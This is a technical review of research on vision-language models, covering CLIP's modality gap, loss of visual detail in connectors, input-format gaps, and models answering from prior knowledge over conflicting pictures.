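A model that ignored word order would represent "the dog chases the man" and "the man chases the dog" with the same vector. Both captions would be equally similar to any picture, so the model could do no better than chance at picking the right one. Such a model could still achieve a low loss, because the words "dog", "man" and "chases" are enough to single out the right caption in almost any batch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, found that CLIP-like models came close to this behaviour, and that a model could do well on the usual retrieval tests without using word order. To fix this, they added captions with swapped words to the batch as wrong answers, which makes word order useful for telling captions apart.

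Image embeddings can leave out visual details that captions rarely mention. Two photographs may show the same dog on the same lawn, facing left in one and right in the other. People would caption both "a dog on a lawn", so training does little to separate their embeddings. Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, collected pairs of visibly different images that CLIP represents with nearly identical vectors.

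Nearly identical vectors may still encode the difference between the two dogs. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are 0.14 apart, and a network that takes them as input might learn to amplify that difference. A system that only compares similarities with captions does not amplify it, so its user may be unable to tell the dogs apart from the results even if the vectors encode the difference.

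Negation is hard for a related reason. People seldom write captions about what a picture lacks, and when they do, an encoder can usually match the picture from the other words, such as "street" in "a street with no cars". A search for that phrase may then return streets full of cars, because "cars" contributes to the query's vector much as it would without the "no". Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that models often treat a negated description much like an affirmative one. The loss doesn't prevent a model from learning about absences, but the captions have to mention them often enough. In the digit dataset of Schrodi and colleagues, "no swelling" is a single token and as common in the full captions as "swelling", so a model can learn it like any other word.

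Most of the encoders in these three studies date from before 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how often the newest ones fail. The cause of the failures remains wherever a model can match the captions in a training batch to their images without using the detail in question.

### The modality gap

In a shared embedding space one would expect a photograph of a dog to lie next to the caption "a dog on a beach". In CLIP it lies closer to the caption than to other captions, but it is usually closer still to unrelated photographs. The standard measure of this separation is the difference between the two averages:

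g = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ

Here xᵢ is the vector of image i, yᵢ is the vector of caption i, and each has length 1. The size of the gap is the length of g. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) examined g for five versions of CLIP and SigLIP on several datasets. They pooled the image and text vectors and found the direction along which the pool varies most. In 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, this direction accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and text vectors, and position along it separated images from texts without error.

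Measuring the gap as a difference of averages can mislead. If every caption lay far from its own picture but the image and text points had the same centre, the measured gap would be zero. Removing the difference also does not make images and texts alike. After Sharma and Saxena subtracted each modality's average from its vectors, the vectors could still be told apart by modality in 21 of the 23 combinations.

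### Why does the gap appear?

*Mind the Gap* (Liang et al., 2022) described the gap and attributed it to initialisation, the random state of the encoders before training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two separate networks produce two separate cones. Training then matches the image-text pairs but does not bring the cones together.

In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) explain why training might leave the gap in place. They start from two tight clusters far apart, one of images and one of captions. Under their assumptions, the first steps of training remove the variation within each cluster along the line that joins them. All images then share one position on that line and all captions share another, so the gap adds the same amount to every squared distance between an image and a caption. That constant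 cancels out of the loss, so training no longer moves the points along the line. Training still aligns the pairs in all other directions, and the loss ends close to zero while the gap remains.

Mager and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to the loss itself. They trained two encoders on pairs of handwritten digits and gave both the same initial weights, so there was no gap at the start. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' average vectors drifted 0.75 apart, and a simple classifier always identified which encoder a vector came from. At 0.09, the distance was only 0.07. They explain this by errors that the model can't avoid. When some wrong captions score higher than the right one, a low temperature makes the loss from these errors very large. The model can reduce the loss without correcting the errors by making all the similarities more alike, which crowds the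 captions into a cluster away from the image.

Sparse captions produce such unavoidable errors, so this account partly agrees with that of Schrodi and colleagues. Mager and colleagues rotated, cropped and distorted each copy of a digit separately, so even their pairs of digits were not identical. In a comparable experiment, Schrodi and colleagues used pairs of identical photographs and identical initial weights, and the gap after training was 0.058. It rose to 0.265 when they cropped one photograph in half of the cases. The loss alone therefore produced a small gap, and the mismatch made it more than four times as large.

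Chowers and colleagues dispute that poor captions cause the gap. They analyse a case in which two images share one caption and show that the loss is lowest when all three vectors coincide, which leaves no gap. But with only one caption, there are no wrong captions to push an image away from, and Schrodi and colleagues' explanation depends on that push. In their own small example, with two images, two captions and a third of the pairs mismatched, the lowest loss they could find came with a gap.

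Results from larger models are stronger evidence than either of these toy cases. Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP on millions of real captions and found that the gap was smaller with full captions than with captions cut to a half or a quarter. They also compared models trained on a web dataset before and after poorly matched pairs were filtered out, and the gap was smaller with every filter they tried.

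Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which the image vectors and the text vectors fall into two different flat subspaces. They measure the gap as the angle between the average image vector and the average text vector. They prove that, in their model of training, this angle is zero at the lowest possible loss, even if the vectors of each modality are confined to a cone. With dimension collapse, however, the angle can only shrink to the smallest angle between the two subspaces. In the simulations of Chowers and colleagues, by contrast, a gap formed without any collapse, and two collapsed sets of points ended up without a gap. Both results can be right, because Yi and colleagues describe the lowest possible loss under a fixed constraint, whereas the simulations follow training step by step,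 and training can stop before it reaches that loss.

The evidence so far suggests that several causes combine to produce the gap between image and text embeddings. Initialisation usually creates a gap, training does little to close it and can create one at low temperatures, and mismatched captions widen it.

### Does the gap do harm?

Among the 98 models Schrodi and colleagues studied, those with larger gaps between image and text embeddings performed slightly better, probably because model size and training data affect both the gap and performance. When they compared only models trained on the same data, smaller gaps went with better performance in seven of ten comparisons, though most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

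The clearest harm occurs in search over an index that mixes pictures and text. Suppose each vector has one coordinate for modality, +0.4 for images and −0.4 for texts, and the rest represents meaning. If the meaning parts average out, the average image vector and the average text vector are 0.8 apart. Since each vector has length 1, the similarity between two items is the product of their modality coordinates plus 0.84 times the similarity of their meanings. A user searches with the text "a cat asleep on a sofa", and the index holds five items.

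| Item in the index | Similarity of meaning | Modality term | Meaning term | Total | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text: "a dog asleep on a rug" | 0.4 | +0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Text: "a lorry on a motorway" | 0.2 | +0.16 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Photo of a cat asleep on a sofa | 0.5 | −0.16 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 3 |
| Photo of a dog asleep on a rug | 0.3 | −0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 4 |
| Photo of a lorry on a motorway | 0.0 | −0.16 | 0.00 | −0.16 | 5 |

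Both texts rank above all the photographs, so the user sees the text about the lorry before the photograph of the cat. Without the modality term, the photograph of the cat comes first and the text about the lorry falls to fourth place. If the index held only photographs, the term would be −0.16 for every item, so the order would still be right. A model can therefore do well in standard retrieval, where queries and results always belong to different modalities, and still fail in a mixed index.

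Sharma and Saxena found the same effect in real encoders. They scored rankings by NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the first ten results. In mixed indexes of photographs and captions, the score was 0.0002. It rose to 0.2160 when they removed the main gap direction and to 0.2417 when they subtracted each modality's full average. Removing a random direction made no difference. The test was severe because only items of the other modality counted as relevant. On MixBench, a separate test in which a document can hold text, an image or both, subtracting the full averages raised the score from 0.4543 to 0.6892.

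Whether such a correction helps depends on the task and on what it removes. Sharma and Saxena compared four operations commonly described as closing the gap. In the table, standard retrieval is the share of queries whose match appears in the top 1, 5 or 10 results, averaged over the three cutoffs.

| Operation | Classification (percentage points) | Standard retrieval (mean recall) | Mixed retrieval (NDCG@10) |
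| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the average offset along the main gap direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete each item's coordinate along that direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it and rescale the vector to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's full average and rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

In the worked example, every text has the same modality coordinate, but in a real encoder the coordinates vary a little from text to text. In classification, subtracting the offset from the image therefore changes each class name's score by a different amount, and in these tests it changed 27% of the predictions. The net loss of 2.06 points arose because 7.82% of the images went from right to wrong and 5.76% went from wrong to right. Rescaling does further damage because it stretches some candidates' vectors more than others'. Sharma and Saxena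 undid most of that damage in standard retrieval by adjusting the scores for the length of each vector.

Subtracting the full averages seems the best of the four options, particularly for mixed search, although it makes standard retrieval slightly worse. All these figures are averages over versions of CLIP and SigLIP. Sharma and Saxena predicted the effects on a version of CLIP with a different architecture before testing it. They got the direction of change right in 10 of 12 cases but were much less accurate about its size.

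The gap also affects tasks that depend on absolute distances. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, point out that a cat picture's caption can be retrieved as long as it is closer to the picture than any other caption is, but clustering everything about cats requires all the pictures and captions to lie near a common centre. With the coordinates from the worked example, the gap adds 0.4², or 0.16, to every item's squared distance from that centre. In their tests, closing the gap improved clustering by several points and left retrieval about the same.

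### Bug or feature?

Chowers and colleagues ask whether the gap makes a model less robust, meaning more likely to change its answer when its vectors change slightly. CLIP-like models are quite sensitive to such changes. Replacing "a photo of a dog" with "photograph of the dog", and doing the same for the other classes, can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%.

If an image could match either of two captions, and y is its position relative to the midpoint between them, the nearer caption depends on the dot product of y with the difference between the captions. If the gap between image and text embeddings is perpendicular to that difference, moving the image along the gap leaves the dot product unchanged. Random noise in the captions adds an error to the dot product, and the typical size of this error is proportional to the length of y. If y has length 1, with 0.8 along the gap and 0.6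 perpendicular to it, closing the gap shortens y to 0.6 and reduces the typical error by 40%, while the margin between the two captions stays the same. The noise is therefore less likely to change which caption is nearer.

Chowers and colleagues found that, for several models, closing the gap made answers more stable under random noise and under quantisation, which stores vectors at lower precision to save space. Accuracy without noise did not change. Accuracy under noise also rose in a question-answering test where they swapped in other correct answers and randomly chosen wrong ones, although their mathematical assumptions don't hold there. Swapping answers is also only loosely similar to rephrasing a question.

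Sharma and Saxena lost two points of accuracy by subtracting an offset, while Chowers and colleagues lost none, because the two teams used different methods. Chowers and colleagues first removed from the gap vector every component along which the captions differ from one another. They then shifted all the captions by what was left. This changes an image's squared distance to every caption by the same amount, so the nearest caption stays the same. In some models, little of the gap vector is left after the first step, so the shift barely improves robustness. A looser version closes more of the gap but loses some accuracy.

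Schrodi and colleagues see some use in the gap, because it lets a model express uncertainty. When the right caption is hard to predict from the picture, the probabilities in the loss should be spread over several captions. A higher temperature would spread them for all pictures, whereas moving vectors apart can spread them for individual pictures. To test this, they took a model trained on full captions and continued its training on captions cut to a quarter. The gap grew considerably more when the temperature was frozen than when it could change, and the model reached similar uncertainty in both cases. This suggests that the gap is useful during training but doesn't show that it is useful afterwards, so it may still be worth removing from a finished model.

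### Closing the gap in training

Shifting embedding vectors can't restore a detail that the encoder left out, such as which way a dog is facing. Changing the training could in principle affect both the missing details and the gap between image and text embeddings, but experiments so far have mainly measured the gap and performance on retrieval and classification.

In the standard loss, the wrong answers for an image are always captions, so the loss can fall if images and captions move apart. Mager and colleagues removed this shortcut with xNCE, a version in which some of the wrong answers for an image are other images. They continued training a CLIP model on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, with each loss. Mixing 1% of the batch reduced the gap between images and captions from 0.88 to 0.12. Retrieval stayed almost the same, and ImageNet accuracy was 54.0%, compared with 51.9%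 for the standard loss. Mixing half of the batch reduced the gap further, to 0.05, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 46.3%. Raising the temperature to 0.7 instead reduced the gap to 0.02, but accuracy fell to 15.5%, so a small gap does not guarantee a good model.

Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, leave the encoder unchanged and train a small network on top of it, whose outputs are positive numbers that add up to one, like probabilities. They report that this cuts the distance between the modalities' averages by 97–99%. Much of that reduction comes from scale, because many small numbers that add up to one form a very short vector, and distances between short vectors are small. Gupta and colleagues therefore also divide the gap by the spread of the vectors within each modality. On the captioned photographs in Flickr30k, adding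 the constraint to one of their networks reduced the raw gap from 0.246 to 0.022 but increased the adjusted gap from 0.277 to 0.324. On COCO, the adjusted gap fell from 0.438 to 0.239. Retrieval between images and text was slightly worse with the constraint on both datasets, while the results for sound and text were mixed.

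## Is detail lost before the language model, or present and unused?

When a chat assistant misreads an electricity meter, an image encoder that captures more detail should help if the digits never reached the language model, but probably won't if the model received them and didn't use them.

An encoder trained on captions may never represent the digits. If it does, the connector is the next place they could be lost.

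### Two measures of loss in the connector

Li and colleagues compared the vectors entering and leaving the connector in three models: LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA's connector keeps every vector, while the other two reduce the number of vectors.

One of their measures is nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of an image's k closest neighbours in a collection that stay the same after the connector:

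overlap = (number of neighbours shared before and after) / k

Suppose k is 3, and the pictures closest to a photograph of a robin are a wren, a sparrow and a finch. After the connector, the closest three are the wren, the finch and a tennis ball. Two of the three original neighbours remain, so the overlap is 67%. Li and colleagues averaged each image's vectors into one before comparing them, so the measure reflects overall resemblance more than small details. On three sets of photographs, the overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2, and just over 10% for Qwen2.5-VL.

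Their other measure is reconstruction error. They trained a separate network to recover the encoder's vectors from the connector's output, then calculated how far off it was at each patch:

error = ‖original vector − reconstructed vector‖²

This shows where in a picture the vectors are hard to recover. In one example, LLaVA answered "18" when asked for the fifth number in a photograph, which was "8". Several patches showing the relevant area were among the ten with the highest error, which is consistent with detail being lost before the language model. However, "18" contains the right digit, so a mistake about where one number ends and the next begins would also explain the answer.

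Across many photographs, the link between reconstruction error and caption quality is weak. Li and colleagues scored captions of COCO photographs by their agreement with human captions. For Idefics2, the average score was 66.13 for the quarter of photographs with the lowest reconstruction error and 40.84 for the quarter with the highest. For LLaVA, the scores were 86.96 and 73.98. But the correlation between error and score for individual photographs was only −0.21 for Idefics2 and −0.08 for LLaVA, and it was practically zero for Qwen2.5-VL. The link may also not be causal, because clutter could make a photograph hard both to reconstruct and to describe.

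Li and colleagues acknowledge that the error may come from the reconstruction network rather than the connector. Their results suggest that this is a serious problem. On the same LLaVA vectors, a simple three-layer network had an error of 0.050, compared with 0.237 for a larger transformer. They used the simple kind for LLaVA and transformers for the other two models, so those models' much higher errors may partly reflect the choice of network. For Qwen2.5-VL, the average error was 1.069 on all five datasets they report, which suggests that its network learned little from the pictures. A failed reconstruction therefore doesn't establish that the connector lost the information, although a successful one shows that the information survived.

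### Total and usable information

Li and colleagues also tested whether they could use the vectors to find photographs of the same bird species. For each photograph, they searched a collection of 200 species and recorded recall at 5, which measures how often a matching picture is among the five closest. They compared vectors by ordinary distance and by inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results.

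| Model | Distance, before connector (%) | Distance, after (%) | Inner product, before (%) | Inner product, after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | 21.82 | 17.22 | 24.78 | 20.49 |
| Idefics2 | 30.81 | 25.28 | 30.98 | 25.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.74 | 26.44 | 24.23 | 26.70 |

Distance-based recall fell by about a fifth for LLaVA and about 18% for Idefics2, but more than doubled for Qwen2.5-VL. The paper's text gives LLaVA's fall as 41.4%, but the figures in its table amount to 21%.

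By the data-processing inequality, Qwen's connector can't have added information about the species, so it must have made the existing information easier to use. Usable information is what a particular method can recover from a set of vectors, which may be less than the total that an ideal method could recover.

For example, suppose each vector has two numbers, one for the species and one for the background. A user searches with a photograph at (0, 5). Another photograph of the same species is at (0, 9), and one of a different species against the same background is at (1, 5). Their distances from the query are 4 and 1, so the search returns the wrong species. If the connector divides the background number by 20, the distances become 0.2 and 1, and the search returns the right species.

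The connector has lost no information, because multiplying by 20 restores the original vectors. But the nearest neighbour has changed, so the overlap for k = 1 is zero. A low overlap is therefore poor evidence that information was lost. If the connector deleted the background number, it would lose information, but the search would still return the right species.

When measured by inner product, Qwen's recall was 24.23% before the connector and 26.70% after it. Most of the apparent gain under ordinary distance was therefore information that was already present but that ordinary distance had missed. A language model can combine vectors in far more complicated ways than either search method, so the amount of information it can use may differ from what either method measures.

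### What the encoder supports and what the model answers

The evidence that detail is present but unused comes from models that answer badly even though their encoders have the relevant information. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested each of four image encoders alone and as part of a model built on Vicuna. Each encoder's weights were the same in both tests.

In one task, the model sees a picture with one dot and a second picture of the same scene with four dots labelled A to D. It must say which of the four marks the same point as the first dot. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared the vector of the patch under the first dot with the vectors under the other four and chose the most similar. They also asked the full model the same questions with a blank image. The table gives the results for CLIP's encoder.

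| Task | Encoder alone (%) | Full model (%) | Full model, blank image (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match a point in two views of a scene | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Say which of two objects is nearer | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Choose the painting in the same style | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
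| Find the odd object out | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

Giving the full model the picture improved its accuracy by about two points at most, except on painting styles. The drop in accuracy from the encoder alone to the full model was even larger with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. Its accuracy at matching points in two views fell from 81.9% alone to 17.0% in the full model.

Fu and colleagues applied the same direct comparisons to the image vectors after the connector and inside the language model. Comparing the vectors still gave the right answers through most of the model's layers, although accuracy on some tasks fell in the last layer. The connector had therefore not removed the information necessary for these tasks. The tests did not include a connector that condenses as heavily as Idefics2's.

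The comparison favours the encoder. The researchers specified which patches to compare and how, whereas the full model had to find the dots, read their labels and interpret the question. For the depth task, they also trained an extra network to read the encoder's vectors. The results show that the information was available, but not that a language model could easily find it. The developers of these models had trained only the connector to work with pictures, but Fu and colleagues found the same kind of drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

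Other researchers test for unused information with probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal vectors. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that probes both before and after the connector were at least 99.47% accurate on two simple tasks, one about a pair of circles and one about counting line crossings. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports similar results for counting objects in synthetic pictures. In Qwen3-VL-8B, probes recovered the right count almost perfectly, and could do so at earlier layers than those where the model's own answer was easiest to predict. This suggests that the model represents the right count before it forms its answer.

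A probe might succeed by using a pattern that the language model never uses, so experiments that change the model's behaviour are stronger evidence. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used a model's attention in its deeper layers to locate the relevant part of the picture, then masked the input to highlight that part. This improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training. Masking adds no information about the scene, so the evidence must already have been in the picture's vectors.

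A detail can also become more usable and then less usable within the same language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that the image vectors became gradually better for segmentation (separating a picture into regions) over the first two thirds of the layers, then much worse. The early improvement must be in how usable the information is, because the language model has no other view of the picture. The later decline may be harmless if the model has already copied what it needs into the vectors it uses to write its answer.

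### Failures of combination

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compose and Fuse*, blame failures in multimodal reasoning mainly on integration rather than perception. They gave four open models short logic puzzles. Facts such as "Bob is curious" were presented as written sentences, synthetic speech or simple diagrams. Rules such as "Curious people are purple" were always in text, and each question had four possible answers.

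On puzzles that needed three facts, average accuracy was 94.6% when all three came as text, 82.4% when they all came as speech, and 73.2% when they all came as diagrams. It fell to 52.0% when each fact came in a different modality. If the models' only problem were reading diagrams, they should have done better on the mixed puzzles than on the ones with three diagrams. The effect varied considerably between models, and Phi-4 Multimodal scored almost the same on the mixed puzzles (79.1%) as on the diagrams (80.0%).

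Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models only to identify the facts, which they did almost perfectly. The models did substantially better on the puzzles when they had to list all the facts first and then reason from the list. The list contained only information the models could already extract from the diagram, so they had previously been failing to use it.

Wang and colleagues deliberately made the facts easy to perceive. This isolates integration well, but it can't show that perception is rarely the problem with ordinary photographs. A meter reading in poor light is much harder to extract than the words "Bob" and "curious" in a diagram.

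### The input-format gap

A model may answer a question correctly when a user types it and incorrectly when the user uploads a screenshot of the same words. The difference in accuracy between the two formats is the input-format gap. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, call it a "modality gap", but that term also refers to the separation between image and text vectors, which is a different phenomenon.

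The researchers tested seven models on seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 93.56% correctly when the problems were given as text and 30.71% when they were given as images. Its accuracy on the images rose to 94.77% when it first transcribed each problem and then answered the transcript in a separate step, so it could read them. Two of the other models had practically no gap, with GPT-5.2 scoring 95.83% on text and 96.51% on images, and InternVL3.5-8B scoring 95.30% on both.

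The main difference Sun and colleagues found between text and image inputs was the length of the models' responses. Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images. With images, it often answered without writing out its working. This makes multi-step arithmetic much harder, because the model has no written intermediate results to build on.

Sun and colleagues classified 4,195 errors, using categories that GPT-5.2 proposed and people reviewed and organised. Calculation errors rose from 11.1% of errors with text input to 16.7% with image input, and answer-format errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that image input leaves a model's knowledge and logic intact but suppresses step-by-step reasoning.

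The percentages alone can't establish this, because they are shares of the errors rather than of the questions. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a set of typed questions and 300 on the same questions shown as images. Calculation errors would rise from about 11 to 50, but a type of error that accounts for 30% of the total in both formats would also rise, from 30 to 90.

A training experiment by Sun and colleagues provides better evidence. They collected Qwen3-VL-8B's correct solutions to typed problems, then trained the model to produce the same solutions from images of those problems. With the encoder unchanged, accuracy on images rose from 30.71% to 92.72%, so the encoder was already supplying enough information. Training only the encoder also raised accuracy, to 85.29%, which shows that a gain from training one component doesn't prove that the fault was in that component. Fu and colleagues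 found that training the language model brought the largest gain on most of their tasks, but this is therefore weaker evidence that the language model was at fault.

Part of the gap comes from the artificial look of the test images. Changing only the font altered accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and handwriting lowered it the most. On questions about scientific papers, where the images were pages from the original PDFs, most models did better with images than with text. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 51.92% with text and 77.25% with page images. Results on Wikipedia pages were mixed, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 97.50% with text to 71.69% with images.

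### Which explanation fits which task?

Loss of detail before the language model is most plausible in tasks that depend on fine detail, such as reading small print or a serial number. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, most models kept their accuracy when the question images were reduced to half resolution, but did much worse at lower resolutions. At some point the letters have too few pixels to tell apart, and no later stage can recover them. The cause of errors in reading handwriting is harder to identify, because a model may receive every stroke and still fail to recognise an unfamiliar script.

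Detail that is present but unused is the better explanation for failures at matching points, judging depth and counting simple shapes, where direct comparisons or probes recover much more than the model's answers show. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) proposes that part of this pattern arises because models do best when they can name what is in an image. A model can easily match a dog's left ear across two photographs by its name, but points on a bare wall have no names, so a model that relies on words has little to compare.

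Losing visual detail may not matter much for questions about the general content of a picture. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) interfered with self-attention, the mechanism by which vectors draw information from one another, in three models with CLIP encoders. When the image vectors contained less information about the surrounding parts of the image, the language model could largely compensate. It can do this only if the necessary information is still spread across the vectors.

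A model can fail to answer a question that requires both recognition and knowledge because the information it needs from the image becomes usable too late. If a user uploads a photograph of a bridge and asks who designed it, the model has to identify the bridge and then recall the designer. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue that these two steps make many models worse at recalling facts from pictures than from text. The early layers of a language model do much of the recall, and the bridge's identity may not be available until after those layers.

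Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, report results that fit this account from PaliGemma-3B, an 18-layer model. They replaced the image vectors in its last three layers with the corresponding vectors from layers 2 to 4, and the output barely changed. The same replacement for text changed the output drastically. The image vectors apparently undergo little processing between those layers, and the model pays most attention to them near the end. But the output would also barely change if the late image vectors had little influence on it. Most of the tests used only 100 to 200 samples, so the results are preliminary.

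For some tasks, the evidence can't yet show whether detail is lost before the language model or present and unused. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes probes on 14 image encoders, including those of ten current models, and compares them with probes trained on shuffled answers. A probe that does no better than the shuffled version has failed to find the information. The information may still be present, according to the paper, because the probes use the average of all the patch vectors in each view, and a detail confined to a few patches may barely change that average.

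## What does a model answer when the picture contradicts the text or its prior knowledge?

A model's prior knowledge or the accompanying text can override a detail in a picture, even when that detail reaches the language model in usable form. If someone uploads a picture of a five-legged dog and asks how many legs it has, the model may answer "four" because dogs normally have four legs. In this case, the picture conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. If the picture shows an ordinary dog but the user's message calls it a cat, the picture conflicts with the text. These conflicts need separate tests because only the second involves giving the model a false statement.

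Ordinary photographs can't show whether a model relies on the image or on its prior knowledge, because the two usually agree. A model that says every dog has four legs will nearly always be right, even if it ignores the photograph. Researchers therefore use counterfactual inputs, which they alter so that the true answer differs from the expected one.

### Animals with an extra leg

For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. After discarding unclear pictures, they kept 91: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They saved each picture at three resolutions, for a total of 273 images. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier tests often included a false claim in the question, so a wrong answer could have come from the question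 rather than from the model's prior knowledge.

On average, five models counted the legs correctly for 2.12% of the altered animals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got none right, and GPT-4.1 did best with 9.52%. Of the wrong answers, 94.14% were the animal's usual number of legs. All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures, but that check used only 66 pictures across six kinds of subject. GPT-5, which the team tested later, scored 4.76% on the altered animals.

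The extra legs were visible enough for Moondream-2B, a far smaller model, to get 74.36% of the same questions right. Its counting function outputs a location for each leg, and the researchers counted the locations. The model therefore never had to produce a number and could not default to the usual number of legs.

The researchers ran similar tests on logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. They then changed the pictures or the prompts to see what would improve accuracy. The table gives the original five models' average accuracy across all seven tasks, so the effects on the animal task alone may differ.

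| Change to the test | Accuracy on altered pictures (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17.05 |
| Subject's name written above the picture | 12.56 |
| Instruction to answer only from what is visible | 18.92 |
| Request to double-check the first answer | 19.75 |
| Background removed | 38.14 |

Asking a model to look again improved results by less than three points. Removing the background helped far more, and Vo and colleagues conclude that the surroundings lead models to give the expected answer. This is plausible because an animal's legs are harder to recognise as a dog's without the rest of its body. Cropping also leaves less of the picture to search, which may explain part of the gain.

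The expectation can even come from the picture itself. In the grid task, the number of marks in each cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. The researchers had invented these grids, so no model could have memorised them. When models miscounted the marks in the cell that broke the pattern, they gave the number that would have fitted it 56.02% of the time.

### Newer models and more subjects

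*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows a subject with the usual number of some part, and the other shows it with a different number, such as a giraffe with five heads instead of one. Models chose from four options, including the true count and the usual one. The majority answer from people who saw each picture for at most 25 seconds was right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Across 16 models, accuracy averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones.

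The usual count made up 77% of the models' errors. If the models had simply counted badly, it should have made up roughly a third, because there were three wrong options.

The test included several models from 2026. Anthropic's Sonnet 5, released in June, had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Two models with open weights, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did best on altered pictures. GPT-5.6 Luna, from a family OpenAI released in July, also scored below both. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in these runs, so the commercial models might do better in normal use. Switching it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points on average.

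The average near 50% on *CounterCount* is not comparable with the 2.12%, because the two tests differ too much. *CounterCount* covers 379 subjects, many of them easier than animal legs. Accuracy on altered pictures was 82% for houses and 20% for bugs. The multiple-choice format explains little of the difference between the two results, because accuracy was still 46.8% when models had to supply the number themselves.

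The studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Vo and colleagues found that the larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, gave the expected answer more often than the smaller ones. They suggest that more knowledge leads to more bias. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in most of the model families they tested, with Gemma-3 as the exception. Larger models may have stronger priors but also read pictures better, so the net effect could go either way.

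### Did the evidence reach the language model?

Vo and colleagues tested whether evidence of a fifth leg reaches the language model in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. They trained probes to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using the model's internal vectors. The probes were 95.26% accurate on the encoder's output, 91.24% after the connector and 89.08% in the language model's last layer. Yet the model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The researchers conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg, but the language model overrides this evidence with memorised knowledge.

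There are two reasons for caution. The five-legged animals had gone through an extra round of editing, so the probes might have detected traces of that editing rather than the extra leg. The researchers also asked the model to tell four rectangles from five. It was right 65.52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although the probes were almost perfect. This model is therefore poor at telling four from five even when it has no strong prior about the number.

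Alzahrani and colleagues made some components of larger models attend more to the region of the picture with the counted parts. This adds no information about the scene, yet accuracy on altered pictures rose in all 14 models they tried, by 3.3 points on average. The result suggests that the models already had some of the evidence but underused it. But the gain is small, and it is an upper estimate for this method because the team tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model.

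Blurring everything except the counted parts, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. The usual count therefore seems to influence the answer when the model recognises the subject in the picture, whether or not the question names it.

### Words that contradict the picture

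Words in the user's message go to the language model as text tokens, while words written in a picture pass through the image encoder with the rest of the picture.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written over it and asked them to name the animal they saw. Six of the models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "Dog" in all 50 English trials. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "Dog" 38 times and "Cat" 12 times. When the researchers asked in Chinese, all seven answered "Dog" every time.

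Zheng and colleagues point out that a line drawing has few visual features and that some models might give more weight to a realistic photograph. All 50 trials used the same drawing, so they show that the answer is stable but not that it would be the same for other pictures. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers interpret the result as strong evidence that text dominates, but it shows a word within the picture outweighing a drawn shape, not a user's message outweighing an image.

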